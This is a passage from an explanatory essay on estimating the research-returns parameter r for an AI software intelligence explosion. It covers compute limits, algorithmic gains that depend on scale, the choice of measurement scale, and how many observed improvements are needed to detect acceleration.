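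Computing power also matters because a software explosion assumes a fixed number of chips. If labor has a third of the weight in research, only a third of each gain returns as research effort, and r would have to be above three for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill find that this correction puts all their estimates below one. The correction depends on how easily labor can replace computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle, and Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment.

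### Gains that need larger training runs

Nobody observes the efficiency of algorithms directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists measure productivity. This method of estimating efficiency works well if a better algorithm saves the same percentage of computation at every scale, but for much of the progress so far, the percentage saved seems to vary with scale.

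Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this matters for a loop with a fixed number of chips. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training, and suppose that

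capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing, because the company lacks the computing power to use the better algorithms. Data from years when T was growing would show algorithms improving steadily, and an estimate of r based on those data could be well above one, even though an explosion with the chips held fixed would stall almost at once.

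The history may also reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to have far more computing power each year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale and little reason to look for ones that don't need it. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers would presumably look for other kinds of algorithms, but we can't tell from the record how much they would find.

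### Human records and AI researchers

Even a perfect measurement of r from past data would describe research done by humans. Economists designed the research equation for economies in which effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, effort might grow by several factors of ten within a few years. Ho and Whitfill think the equation could be badly wrong then.

Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing power into a single quantity of research effort, and explicitly assume that all of it meets the same difficulty. They need this assumption to predict what AI will do from data about people. The assumption might fail if AI is much better at some kinds of improvement than at others.

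Differences in researchers' intelligence also make r hard to measure. If doubling researchers' capability is worth much more than doubling their number, the effective value of r is higher than the historical one. But if the result that matters is intelligence rather than efficiency, it has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower. Ho and Whitfill know of almost no data on either point. Tadepalli models an AI with better judgment than any human researcher as merely more efficient at the same tasks, and he acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment about what to research.

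Ho and Whitfill conclude that people have already got most of what they can from the existing records, and that experiments would now teach them more. They propose three:

- Train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from better data. If most progress came from data, an explosion would be less likely.
- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software.
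- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, a shortage of computing power would matter less.

The third experiment needs training runs as large as those of the leading companies, so very few organizations could do it properly. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate, partly because the underlying model could still be wrong.

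Companies could fill some of the gaps just by disclosing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI for their own research, and little on the computation used to train models since 2024. Tadepalli would first seek better estimates of the rate of efficiency progress, the largest source of uncertainty in his simulation.

### Software has no natural unit

Neutrons are separate objects, and two people who count the same neutrons should get the same number. The ratio of two counts is also the same whether the neutrons are counted singly or in thousands. Precision depends mostly on counting for long enough, since 10,000 counts fix a rate to within about 1 percent.

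The software level can't be counted, and r depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one person measures software by its training efficiency and another uses the square of that number. Each time the first measure doubles, the second doubles twice. The two people agree on every recorded fact, but the second person's r is twice as large.

The threshold also depends on the scale used to measure software. It is at an r of one only if doubling the software level doubles the research that the same chips can do. If research capacity is proportional to training efficiency, the second person's threshold is at two.

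Most estimates of r measure something other than research capacity. Epoch AI warns that its vision figure concerns training efficiency and its reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Neither is quite the quantity in the model, so the threshold of r = 1 means less for them. If each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, an r of 0.8 for training efficiency becomes 1.6 for software. Their conversion rate is itself an estimate, and it affects the result about as much as the growth rates do.

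Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale, as in Ord's chess example and in measures of reliability. Suppose an AI system fails once in 10 tasks, a year later once in 100, and a year after that once in 1,000. The average number of tasks between failures grows tenfold each year, but the success rate goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, which looks like a slowdown.

If the time between failures went to infinity at some date, the success rate would simply reach 100 percent. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations gave infinite values that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's test, but the system could still lack abilities that the test does not cover.

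If software reaches infinity at a finite date on one scale, it also does so on any other scale that rises without limit whenever the first one does. For example, if a quantity becomes infinite in two years, so does its logarithm. Growth before then could still be faster than exponential on one scale but not on the other.

### Why a limited record can't settle the outcome

Ord's warning about relying on returns over a limited period applies even when growth is clearly speeding up, because a growth rate can keep rising without growth being singular. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would never reach infinity. But someone who knew only the standard research equation would conclude from those three months that r is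 above one and that the model reaches infinity at some date.

The problem is worse near a threshold because a very small difference in returns changes the long-run result there, and measurements of AI are still rough. Ord thinks this limits what companies can learn from their internal tests and what regulators can base rules on. A reactor engineer faces the same sensitivity near k = 1 but has far more precise measurements.

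### Telling acceleration from steady growth

A more modest question is whether progress has begun to accelerate at all. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how soon an observer could tell. In its model, improvements arrive at random times and each multiplies the software level by the same factor. As software gets better, the average wait for the next improvement gets shorter if r is above one and stays the same if r is exactly one. Randomness changes the date at which the software level becomes infinite, but the threshold is still r = 1.

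In the most favorable case, the observer sees each improvement as it happens, knows the starting rate, and only has to choose between steady exponential growth and acceleration of a known strength. The question is how many improvements the observer must see before the chance of choosing wrongly is at most 5 percent, whichever is true.

For their illustration, Li and colleagues use the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues, which make r about 1.4, and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The answer depends on how large each improvement is:

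| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until then | Software level by then | Average months left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6 times | 10 |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 | 17 times | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 512 times | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000 times | 0.3 |

An observer can detect the acceleration while most of the time remains if progress consists of many small improvements, but only very late if it consists of a few large ones. By the ninth doubling, research is already going about 11 times as fast as at the start.

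Each improvement raises the rate of the next by a fixed percentage, so the difference from steady growth builds up, and the wait for the hundredth improvement is much more informative than the wait for the tenth. The total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements and the square of the effect of each one. If improvements are a tenth as large, it therefore takes only about four or five times as many of them to provide the same evidence.

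A real observer would know much less. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the observer to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration might be too slight to detect yet.

That last case matters because several estimates of r are close to one. With r at 1.07, λ at 1 and improvements of 1 percent each, the formula gives about 425 improvements instead of 130. From the same starting pace, these improvements take about two years and make software almost 70 times better.

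Real observers also see papers, experiments and new models, not a clean, dated list of improvements. But they may have information that the model leaves out, such as a company's own records of how much AI contributes to each advance. Li and colleagues stress that their figures illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast AI development.

They also show how uncertainty about r affects a forecast. They take a range of 0.73 to 2.09, the same as Ho and Whitfill's for computer vision, and treat it as a probability distribution. The chance that r is above one is then about 74 percent. If r is above one, the model reaches infinity after a median of 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of taking more than five years and a 7 percent chance of taking more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above one are possible and imply extremely long waits.
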